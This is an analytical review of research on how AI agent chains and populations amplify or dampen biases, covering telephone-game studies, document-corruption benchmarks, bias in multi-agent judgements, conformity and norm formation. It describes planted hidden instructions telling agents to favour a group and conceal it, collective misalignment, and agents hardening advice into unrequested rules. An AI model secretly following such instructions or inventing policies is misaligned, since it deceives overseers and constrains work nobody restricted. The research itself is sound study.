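Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied a slower kind of chain, in which each generation of a model learns from text that the previous generation wrote. They ran one chain from ordinary text and another from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, each for ten generations, and measured how systematically the form of sentences followed their meaning. The two chains ended at nearly the same level, 0.31 and 0.33, so the starting text had little lasting effect.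 But in the chain that began with ordinary text, the measure rose for three generations and then fell, so a chain's early direction can be a poor guide to where it will end. Each generation also passed on 50,000 passages through training, which is very different from one agent handing a note to another.

### When agents count the same evidence twice

Even samplers can amplify a preference if they misjudge how much evidence the previous agent's opinion adds. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues) describes a jury that votes by passing round a notepad with pages so thin that each juror can read the previous juror's vote. All the jurors have heard the same trial, and each is 60% confident in the plaintiff's case. They treat the previous vote as new evidence that is 90% reliable, although it is based on the same trial.

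If they voted alone, 60% of such jurors would side with the plaintiff. Along the chain, the share rises to about 67%, and most juries end up voting as a block, usually for the plaintiff but sometimes for the defendant. The chain therefore amplifies the bias even by the strict standard of what one member would do alone. However much the jurors trust one another, though, the long-run share never exceeds about 69%, which is the confidence a single juror would reach by counting the same trial twice.

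Agents are in the same position as the jurors when they all read the same brief along with their predecessor's conclusions, as in Li and colleagues' four-agent chains. The remedy is for an agent not to count agreement from a colleague with the same information as evidence.

### Learning from several predecessors

The theorem about samplers also assumes that each learner has one teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated samplers who each learned from several members of the previous generation. Learners gave the first of two possible grammars a prior probability of 0.6, and 5% of utterances were wrong. With one teacher, 60% of learners ended up using the first grammar. That share rose to 82% with two utterances from two different teachers, and to 98% with three from three teachers. With three teachers, even a prior of 0.51 led to about 98%.

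These learners must choose one grammar even when their teachers disagree, and they choose the majority's grammar disproportionately often, so a small majority in one generation becomes a larger one in the next. If fewer than about 45% of the population use the first grammar at the start, the second takes over, even though every learner's prior slightly favors the first. In the website organization, merging several agents' decisions at each step would protect the template as long as most agents begin with it, but would entrench the custom design once most have switched.

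Pooling has the opposite effect if learners don't have to commit. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (2017), Smith, Perfors and colleagues taught 150 people a miniature language with two interchangeable plural endings, "fip" and "tay". Each generation learned from the previous generation's answers. In chains with one person per generation, the ending soon came to depend on the noun, so "cow" might take "fip" while "pig" took "tay". One person would happen to overuse an ending with one noun, and the next would notice and exaggerate the pattern. In chains with two people per generation, each person's accidental patterns partly hid the other's, so the rules took longer to form.

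In their simulations, pooling the output of up to ten learners slowed the change further, even when every learner strongly preferred consistency. These learners could reproduce a mixture, whereas those in Smith's 2009 model could not. An agent that merges five reports into one recommendation will therefore tend to strengthen the majority view. The disagreement may survive if the agent instead reports that three colleagues wanted a custom design and two wanted a template.

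### One strongly biased member

Real organizations often mix models and roles, so their agents may have different priors. Navarro and colleagues found that such a chain leans towards the members with the strongest views instead of settling at the average of its members' priors. In one simulation, half of the learners expected a grammatical rule to apply 67% of the time but were easily swayed, and the other half expected 9% and were hard to sway. The chain settled at 27%, below the average of 38%, because the easily swayed learners adapted to what they heard much more than the stubborn ones did.

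A few strongly biased members can be enough to bias the whole chain. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% strongly expected the rule to apply. On average, the learners put the chance that the rule would apply at about 52%, but a chain of samplers followed it almost 80% of the time. With pickers, nearly everyone followed it by the hundredth step.

A single agent with a strong disposition can therefore move an organization in a direction that 19 out of 20 of its agents do not favour, without any of the weak shared leans that the five-premise argument relies on. A tester who examines each agent separately can find that disposition, but one who looks only at the average agent will probably miss it.

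### Passing on more at every step

A chain of samplers loses its starting point because every learner gets the same limited amount of data. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that a chain can preserve its starting point indefinitely if the amount of data each learner gets grows with the logarithm of its position in the chain. Each learner then makes fewer mistakes than the one before, and the chance that any learner loses the starting point stays below a chosen limit.

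In the website chain, the formula guarantees at least a 95% probability that any given agent still favors a template if the first agent receives 29 notes, the tenth 43 and the hundredth 58. (Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives a safe amount and not the minimum.) Making the chain ten times longer adds only about 14 notes to the last handoff. But the handoffs have to keep growing, and developers who ask each agent to return only its distilled findings are shrinking them.

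## What happens when language models pass text down a chain?

Most agents pass on prose, where a disposition can show up in length, tone, emphasis or factual content. Perez and colleagues ran a telephone game in which they let texts change as language models passed them down a chain, and measured how the texts changed.

The first agent in each chain got a text written by a person and one of three tasks: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new text, or continue it. Each later agent got the same task and the previous agent's output, but not the original text. Six models, three tasks, 20 starting texts and five runs of each combination made 1,800 chains of 50 steps. At every step, software scored the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5 and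 GPT-4o-mini, so they are far weaker than the models companies now use as agents.

The starting text mattered less when the task was looser. Attractors were strongest in chains that continued a text, weaker in those that took inspiration from it, and weakest in those that rephrased it. Raising one model's temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and inspiration but not for continuing, perhaps because continuing already gave the model so much freedom. An agent told to "develop" a website plan should therefore have more freedom to follow its own dispositions than one told to reformat it.

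The final texts depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model shortened them on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The smaller Llama's texts also ended up less positive than those of four of the other five models. If a company built its chain from both GPT models, their opposite effects on length might partly cancel, which could not happen in a chain built from only one of them.

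Results from a single handoff poorly predicted results further down the chain. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic texts than the smaller Llama, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic. Someone who used single outputs to choose the less toxic model would have picked the wrong one for a long chain.

### Why toxic texts became harmless

Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Whatever the starting text, the toxicity score quickly fell almost to zero. Developers train their models hard to avoid rude language, and any of these models would almost certainly write something polite if left to itself. If so, the chain revealed a disposition that was already strong, though the result looks like a small bias growing with repetition. The disposition was hidden in the first few texts only because the agents stayed close to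 what they were given.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity but hardly changed the level at which toxicity settled, which was already low. They suggest it was already low because developers had filtered rude material out of the raw models' training data.

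Random changes could also explain a drop in toxicity. Most ordinary writing scores near zero for toxicity, and the researchers chose starting texts that covered the whole range of scores. An agent that changed a very toxic text at random would therefore usually make it less toxic, even if the agent had no tendency towards politeness. The results for length are better evidence of a real tendency, since random changes do not easily explain why one model's texts shrink while another's grow.

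A researcher would have to compare the text the chain settles on with what each model writes when given no starting text to tell whether the chain reveals existing dispositions or amplifies them. Perez and colleagues compared later texts with those from the first step, which still depend heavily on the starting text.

### How much the instructions decide

Translation leaves less room for invention than continuing a story. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, from Meta and Mistral, translate 150 news stories, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts from English into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged how many of the facts in each version were supported by the original.

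In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion. By the hundredth round, the compensation was going to a small car. The figure of 50,000 appeared in every round, but what the money was for and who received it changed. The changes have no obvious direction, except perhaps towards a more dramatic accident.

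By the study's measure, news stories lost facts about five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Combining the two models did not reliably help. Through French, the mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone, and through Thai it did better than the weaker model but worse than the stronger one. The most complicated chains passed each document through four other languages before returning it to English. After ten such rounds only about 5% of the facts were right, and after 100 rounds 4% were, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds.

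A long chain doesn't have to keep losing content. When Meta's model translated through French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or modify any detail also preserved more of the facts. Each of these two tests used only 30 news stories.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, tests the effect of instructions more directly. It reruns a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which 15 agents passed on a message and were told to be "as accurate as possible", or words to that effect. The rerun used GPT-3.5 and sent each of 20 messages down five chains under each of three conditions: agents were told to be accurate, given no instruction about accuracy, or told to be as inaccurate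 as possible.

Without the order to be accurate, the messages lost their meaning faster. The gap grew by about 0.011 per handoff, or about 0.16 over the whole chain, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning. The reviewers report no statistically significant difference between agents with no order and agents told to be inaccurate. But that comparison narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.079), so it is weak evidence that the two behave alike.

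Instructions can also supply a direction. In another rerun, 30 agents discussed a piece of fake news. The original prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits their existing views. When the researchers deleted that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%.

An instruction like this ruins an experiment meant to show how rumours spread among people. In an organization of AI agents, however, the instructions are part of the system, and *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of machine collectives' own behaviour from its rules. A lean in a relay chain may therefore come from a prompt instead of a model's disposition. If every planner's role description says "be thorough", the website plan may grow no matter which model is swapped into the role.

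### Documents that should come back unchanged

Telephone games use short texts and tasks that few businesses would set. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested language models on tasks closer to office work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

The method uses edits that a second edit can undo. In one case, a model has to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session of the same model then has to merge those files into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. Ten such round trips make a chain of 20 edits. Only the first session sees the original, so later sessions can't check their work against it.

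For each field, the researchers wrote a program that scores how closely the final document matches the original. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits.

Three of the strongest models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) were ready. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in only 11 fields.

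These figures are already dated. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three leaders and probably lose less.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing them and running code, and all four did worse, by about six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Such tools could let a model search and replace or run a program instead of retyping a whole document, but the models often rewrote files by hand anyway. They also had to take in two to five times as much text.

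Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that this basic set-up does not represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with domain-specific tools and checks between steps. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems.

### Do the losses compound?

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "compounding over long interaction". This could mean that losses pile up, that each edit destroys the same proportion of what is left, or that existing errors cause further ones, so the damage speeds up. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after the first round trip of two edits. If every round trip had done the same proportional damage, it would have kept 0.968^10, or 72%, after 20 edits. It kept 80.9%, so later round trips did less proportional damage on average than the first.

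| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, if the first loss rate had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

All 19 models finished above the level that a constant rate of loss would give, and only GPT-5 was below it at the halfway point. So the losses accumulate, but on average they do not speed up. They also continued in a separate set of 100-edit chains, where GPT-5.4 kept 72.9% after 20 edits and 58.7% after 100.

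The average decline might slow for at least two reasons. Each document came with only five to ten different edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and a model can't lose the same item twice, although the researchers still found new errors in the repeats. The average also mixes easy documents with hard ones, so its decline can slow even if the hard ones keep losing content at a constant rate. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 6.4% of what remains on every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's, but after ten it is about 76%, rather than the 72% it would be if every document lost 3.2% of what remained each time.

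Laban and colleagues also write that the harm from longer documents "snowballs", but their figures show it growing more slowly than the number of round trips. Each extra 1,000 tokens (word fragments) lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and by 3.6, about five times as much, after ten. The evidence for snowballing is better for irrelevant files in the agent's workspace, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 after ten. GPT-5.2 shows a similar pattern. However, a gap of 0.4 points is too small to be a reliable baseline, and for GPT-5.1 the loss only doubled.

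Individual chains don't decline smoothly, as the averages do. Most round trips did little or no harm, while drops of ten points or more in a single round trip account for between 81% and 97% of each model's total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the chains had no such drop in 20 edits. Stronger models had these large drops later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

The argument about weak dispositions instead predicts many small changes in the same direction in nearly every chain. DELEGATE-52 can't rule this out, because its scores measure how much a document changed, not in which direction. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A ledger whose expenses always came back slightly too high could get the same score as one with random errors, though only the first would show a consistent bias. Someone could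 check for such a bias by counting how many of the wrong numbers in the corrupted documents are too high.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Repeating a task many times separates a lean, which shows in the average answer, from disorder, which shows in the spread around it. For numerical answers, statisticians split the expected squared error accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

In the website example, if agents keep everything they inherit, a one-day lean overtakes five days of noise after 25 handoffs. The failures of such chains should therefore become more consistent as the chains get longer.

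In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in single agents. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. Random variation made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning and on programming tasks that took more actions. They suggest that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

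Models reason longest about hard questions, so the difficulty of the questions might explain the result. To allow for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half varied more but was about equally accurate. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make almost any of the possible answers look plausible, while a short one can do this for only a few. The extra variation would then come from the questions, and adding more handoffs to the same task might not increase it.

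RobertM, a harsher critic on LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the random share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply to the post, the research team accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defends the general approach, arguing that measured trends should predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

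RobertM's point about size matters for organizations because companies repeat their work, and a lean that hardly matters in any one project can dominate a company's results for the year. In a chain of ten handoffs with the same one-day lean and five-day noise, random variation makes up 71% of the error in a single website plan. If the company plans 100 websites, the lean adds 1,000 days in total, while the random errors mostly cancel and typically come to only about 158. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect when they averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, which cut the variance in proportion to the size of the group and left the bias unchanged.

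The benchmarks Hägele and colleagues used are also a poor place to look for dispositions. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a chemistry question is probably just mistaken about chemistry. Dispositions are more likely to show in the open-ended questions about safety, but those have no agreed correct answer to measure a bias against, so the researchers could report only how much the answers varied. They also warn that if developers train models towards a badly chosen goal, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

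### When two copies of Claude talk to each other

The best-known example of a clear direction comes from conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that had no task. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report released with the models in May 2025, 90–100% of these conversations soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. They usually moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in Sanskrit, emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

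This differs from random loss because the conversations kept reaching the same unusual state. But each copy could read everything that both had written, so these were not relay chains. The conversations were also about as open-ended as a task can be, and Perez and colleagues found the strongest attractors in open-ended tasks. Giving the models a task or role made a large difference, and in those tests about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

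It is unclear whether the conversations amplified a weak tendency or revealed a strong one. Each copy may have responded warmly to the other and added a little more, so that the theme grew with every exchange, as it would with retention above 1. Or Opus 4 may tend to write about these subjects whenever it has no other task. One test would be to have a single copy write at the same length without a partner. If it ended up writing about the same subjects to the same degree, the second copy would have contributed little.

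## What happens when agents pass judgements down a chain?

Judgements are easier to follow through a chain than stories, because they have only a few possible answers. They are also closer to what organizations do, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Li and colleagues tested whether judgements become more biased as agents pass them on.

### Seventy choices among three people

Li and colleagues began with yes-or-no questions from Anthropic about decisions such as whether a patient should get a kidney or a worker should get a visa. Most models answer yes whoever the person is, which leaves little bias to measure. The researchers therefore rewrote 70 scenarios as choices among three people in nearly identical circumstances but of different ages, genders and races. An agent assigns the three people probabilities that sum to 1 and gives a reason.

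In the basic test, four agents running on the same model answered in turn, and each was given the scenario and all the earlier reasoning. The researchers repeated this with eight models, most of them from 2024.

They measured bias mainly with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when all three people get equal shares and rises as the shares become less equal. With three options, the version in the paper's worked example reduces to

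G = ⅔ × (largest share − smallest share)

An agent that answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.267. If the next agent answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score rises to 0.400. These scores include a factor of ⅔ that the formula in the paper's main text leaves out. Without it, the scores would be 0.4 and 0.6. The averages in the paper fit the version with the factor, and the ratio between two agents' scores is the same in both versions.

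For seven of the eight models, the average score rose by 22% to 65% from the first agent to the fourth. For GPT-4o, this means the typical gap between the most and least favoured person grew from about 12 percentage points to 16, and for DeepSeek-R1 from 40 to 58. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 0.149 to 0.119, although Li and colleagues describe the amplification as consistent.

Giving the agents professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant) produced the same pattern, again with Gemini as the exception. In chains made up of a Judger, an Analyst, a Reflector and a Summarizer, the Reflector, whose job is to evaluate the others' reasoning, lowered the score for six of the eight models, and the Summarizer then raised it for all eight.

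It is hard to tell how much of this comes from passing judgements on and how much from the agents' roles. In one branching network of DeepSeek-R1 agents, the Judger at the start scored 0.28, the lawyer 0.16 and the engineer 0.38. The lawyer's instructions were to "follow laws strictly", which may well have mattered more than its place in the network. The chains of identical agents are better evidence because their agents don't differ in role.

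### An early rise and then a plateau

Li and colleagues also tried three branching networks, and in all of them the last agent scored higher than the first for every model. They then joined four copies of the most densely connected network, a block of six agents, end to end. The table shows the average score at the end of each block, divided by the first agent's score.

| Model | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
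|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both of these, mixed | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1.99 | 2.36 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.77 | 1.85 |
| GLM-4v | 1.91 | 2.23 | 2.43 | 2.56 |

Scores usually rise most in the first block, although DeepSeek-R1's climb more evenly. They then level off, or nearly do, even though they have room to rise. GPT-4o finishes at 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 0.67, and twenty-four agents did not push its judgements much further than twelve had. The curve looks more like the website plan with retention below 1.

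The mixed network's final result fell between those of its two models. Bosnjakovic fairly concludes that buying models from several developers is not an established remedy. However, the test combined only two models, and both became more decided when they worked with copies of themselves, so it can't show what happens when an organization combines models that lean in opposite directions.

Scores still rose when each agent saw only its immediate predecessor's opinion, but by less than when it saw everyone's. The jurors' mistake of double counting may explain the difference.

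### More decided is not the same as more biased

The Gini coefficient does not depend on who gets the largest share. Suppose the first agent gives the youngest person 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each in one case, and gives the oldest 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each in another. By the end of the chain, the person with the largest share in each case has 0.7 and the person at the opposite end of the age range has 0.1. The average Gini coefficient has risen from 0.267 to 0.400, but the average shares of the youngest and the oldest are both still 0.4. The shares have become more unequal within each case without favouring either age group overall.

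Random changes, such as the early fluctuations that Li and colleagues blame for many cascades, can have the same effect. If agents start from nearly equal shares and each nudges them at random, the shares will usually become less equal. Because the score can't be negative, a nudge towards one person in one case doesn't cancel a nudge towards someone else in another.

Li and colleagues conclude that the amplification favours particular groups. Apart from one visa case in which a neutral sentence tipped the chain towards the youngest applicant, their evidence for this is a count of whom the last agent favoured in the 70 scenarios. In a chain of four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the last one tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. But Li and colleagues don't give the same count for the first agent. If the first agent favoured the same people equally often, the chain only strengthened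 that agent's preferences. Counting whom the first agent favoured would settle this without a new experiment.

Some of the choices are also poor tests of prejudice. In one chain, the agents had to choose among kidney patients aged 50, 80 and 90. The first agent gave the 50-year-old 0.8 because younger patients generally benefit for longer, and the second raised this to 0.9. This increase counts as growing bias, although many doctors would give the same reason.

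The agents were also told to consider age, race and gender, and they had no separate option for favouring nobody. The only neutral answer was an equal split, which is awkward to write in round numbers. In the visa case without the extra sentence, a Gemini model answered that the three applicants were equally qualified and gave them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which it treated as the closest it could get to an equal split. That answer scores 0.067, not far below the average of 0.077 for the first GPT-4o agent in a chain.

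Even so, the rise from the first agent to the last is a kind of amplification. The first agent's answers show what one member would do alone, and later agents go further. It is less clear that the chain itself causes this. Four copies of one model that read all the earlier reasoning are not very different from one model that thinks four times as long. A single agent asked to reconsider its answer three times might end up just as decided, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

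### A lean that shrinks as it travels

A better test of direction would use a scale with two ends, so that opposite leans can cancel. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) used a scale from −1 to +1 for judgements about 32 recall votes in Taiwan, which are votes on whether to remove an official from office. Three agents judged each case in turn. All three read the same official evidence, and the second and third also received the previous agent's stance and reason. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

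In some chains the first agent also saw ten real comments from social media, most of them in favour of removing the official. These comments shifted the first agent's judgement 0.171 towards removal, compared with otherwise identical chains without them. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, so more than half of it had disappeared after two handoffs.

Because each chain is matched with an otherwise identical one without the comments, these figures give a fairly direct estimate of retention. The second agent kept 61% of the deviation and the third kept 74% of what was left, or about 68% on average. If each agent in a longer chain kept 68% of what it inherited and added the same small lean of its own, the total would level off at about three times one agent's lean. Retention was higher with comments against removal, at about 84%, which would raise that limit to a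 little over six times. But those comments had so little effect on the first agent that this estimate is very uncertain.

So a shared lean could still grow in such a chain, but not indefinitely. Agents probably retained more of it where one model filled every role, because they repeated the stance they received 76% of the time if it came from the same model and 53% if it came from a different one. The reason they received seemed to influence them more than the number did. When agents received only a stance and a confidence rating, without a reason, the later agents' average distance from their own reading of the evidence fell from 0.097 to 0.021.

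Someone reading the handoffs would have had trouble spotting the cause, because only about 5% of the exposed agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments. The other reasons still shifted in the same direction.

### Adding up planted biases

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether several biased agents do more damage together than the sum of the damage each does alone (*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*). Their agents predicted which students would fail a mathematics course. In the largest pipeline, one agent explained the patterns in the data, a second made predictions and a third acted as judge, with an ordinary statistical predictor as a check.

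The researchers planted the bias with a hidden instruction telling an agent to give female students "strongly more favorable consideration" in borderline cases and not to mention it. They scored the result by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate among women to the rise among men, compared with the same pipeline without the instruction. If the rate falls from 30% to 20% for women and rises from 30% to 35% for men, the score is 0.15.

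For Gemini 3, biasing one of the three agents at a time gave scores of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Biasing all three at once gave 0.366, almost twice as much. Wu and colleagues report similar patterns in other models and call the effect super-additive, but their results for all five models do not support that claim.

| Model | Sum of three separate effects | All three agents biased | One biased agent working alone |
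|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.296 |

The joint effect exceeds the sum for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 and falls short of it for the other three models. The difference for GPT-5.4 is well within the margin of error, so only Gemini 3 shows a clear excess. But in a second set of students, who took a Portuguese course, the joint effect for Gemini 3 was 0.140 and the sum was 0.113, a difference no bigger than the likely error.

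The last column of the table gives a more informative comparison, with a single prediction agent working alone. With four of the five models, three biased agents produced less bias than one biased agent by itself. For Gemini 3, the near-doubling therefore seems to come mostly from the larger pipeline, which limited the bias well when one member was biased but did so poorly when the judge was biased too. The pipeline did not produce more bias than a lone agent.

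The experiment used an explicit, strongly worded instruction, which is not a weak disposition. It shows how a pipeline handles a bias that is already there, but gives little evidence about whether a model's own weak dispositions grow stronger.

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) studied bias that had not been planted, comparing single models with groups of models that discussed financial decisions about men and women. In extreme cases, the groups showed up to ten times as much bias as their member models. This multiple is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since a gap that grows from 0.1 to 1 percentage point has also grown tenfold.

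### When agents keep meeting one another

The strongest evidence that a group can develop a preference its members do not show alone comes from populations, not chains. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two random agents each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and none knew it belonged to a larger group.

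The populations settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and settled on some letters much more often than others. When the choice was between Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds picked the two about equally often, but the populations settled on one more often than the other.

In Llama 3.1, this began in the third round. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. Its choices were still balanced in the second round, but in the third it picked M 56% of the time. The difference came from agents that had failed to match twice, having switched to their partner's letter after the first failure. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. As M became more common, choosing it earned more points, and more agents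 adopted it.

The single agent was therefore biased, but the bias appeared only after a particular run of failures, so a test of first choices could not detect it. A tester could have found it with a single agent by giving it invented histories and swapping the letters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) in effect did this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how one copy of a model responds to every possible memory and used those responses to simulate large populations. In the simulations, larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest.

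Barrie and Törnberg object that models may recognize the game from their training data and know that players are supposed to converge. Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that knowing the game would not tell an agent which letter to converge on. They also found that the models, when asked, described the game as having only two players. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the collective bias, but a weaker defence of convergence itself, because the game awards points for converging.

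A relay chain lacks the feedback that drives these results, because each agent acts once and influences only the agents after it. In the naming game, an agent changes its partner's habits, the partner changes other agents' habits, and the first agent later meets the result and takes it as fresh evidence. Website planners form a chain if each revises a plan once, but they are closer to a population if they spend a week in a shared chat.

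De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, give a formula for what such feedback can do. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group, showed it everyone else's opinions and asked which of two positions it supported. For nearly all of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of supporting the first position followed

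P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the current majority, from −1 (everyone supports the second position) to +1 (everyone supports the first), β is the strength of conformity and h is the agent's own lean. If β = 2 and h = 0.02, an agent that sees an evenly split group supports the first position 52% of the time, a lean that few tests would detect. Yet a large group of such agents settles with about 98% in favour, which is amplification in the full sense because the lean is weak in every member.

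The same formula allows the opposite result. If most of the group starts against the first position, conformity outweighs the lean towards it, and about 98% stay against it. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tried with one Google model, Gemma 3, could trap a group in this way. With other pairs, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group always returned to the position it leaned towards. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* also finds that small biases can strengthen when models debate, and that mixing different agents suppresses the effect.

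Populations can also retain an outside influence that a chain would gradually lose. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 and later removed them. On a question about gender and biological sex, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the removal, although none of the remaining agents remembered the ones that had been removed.

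## Do organizations of agents pursue aims their members do not hold?

When a chain of agents makes a judgement more one-sided, it affects only that judgement. A disposition becomes an organizational aim only if it also shapes future work, including work by agents that never read that judgement. The most likely way for this to happen is for an agent to write the disposition down as a rule.

Suppose an agent planning a website adds user interviews to the plan and notes that they helped on the last project. The next agent shortens the note to "include user interviews" and puts it in the planning template. A third agent treats the template as company policy and sends back any plan without interviews. The bias toward larger projects has not grown, since each plan is still only a few days too long. But an agent without that bias now adds those days too, because the template requires interviews.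 The per-step bias is now in the template rather than in the agents, so it will remain even after the company replaces every agent.

### How advice becomes a prohibition

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, observed this kind of change in chains of people. Participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks. In one of five scenarios, purple berries were poisonous to Glerks. Each participant imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote a message telling their child about the island. They then rated statements from 1 to 6, including one that Glerks were forbidden to eat the berries. In later generations, each person read a randomly chosen message from the previous generation instead of the original text. Each scenario ran for four generations of 90 people.

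Over the generations, more summaries gave only an order ("Don't eat the purple berries") and fewer gave the reason. Average agreement that the act was forbidden rose from 3.48, among people who had read only the original text, to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so these are moderate shifts, but the original text mentioned neither a rule nor a punishment.

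Partington and colleagues attribute the change to two habits. Teachers like to be brief, so they drop the reason for an order, and learners who get an order without a reason tend to assume that there is a rule behind it. The second habit is strong. In another study, the original text said only that Glerks found the berries "icky". People who received an order without a reason rated eating the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than people who received an order with one. This single handoff produced a bigger difference than four generations did in the first study. The chain therefore seems to reveal the second habit by removing the reasons that had kept it in check. A tester could find the same habit by giving one person an order without a reason.

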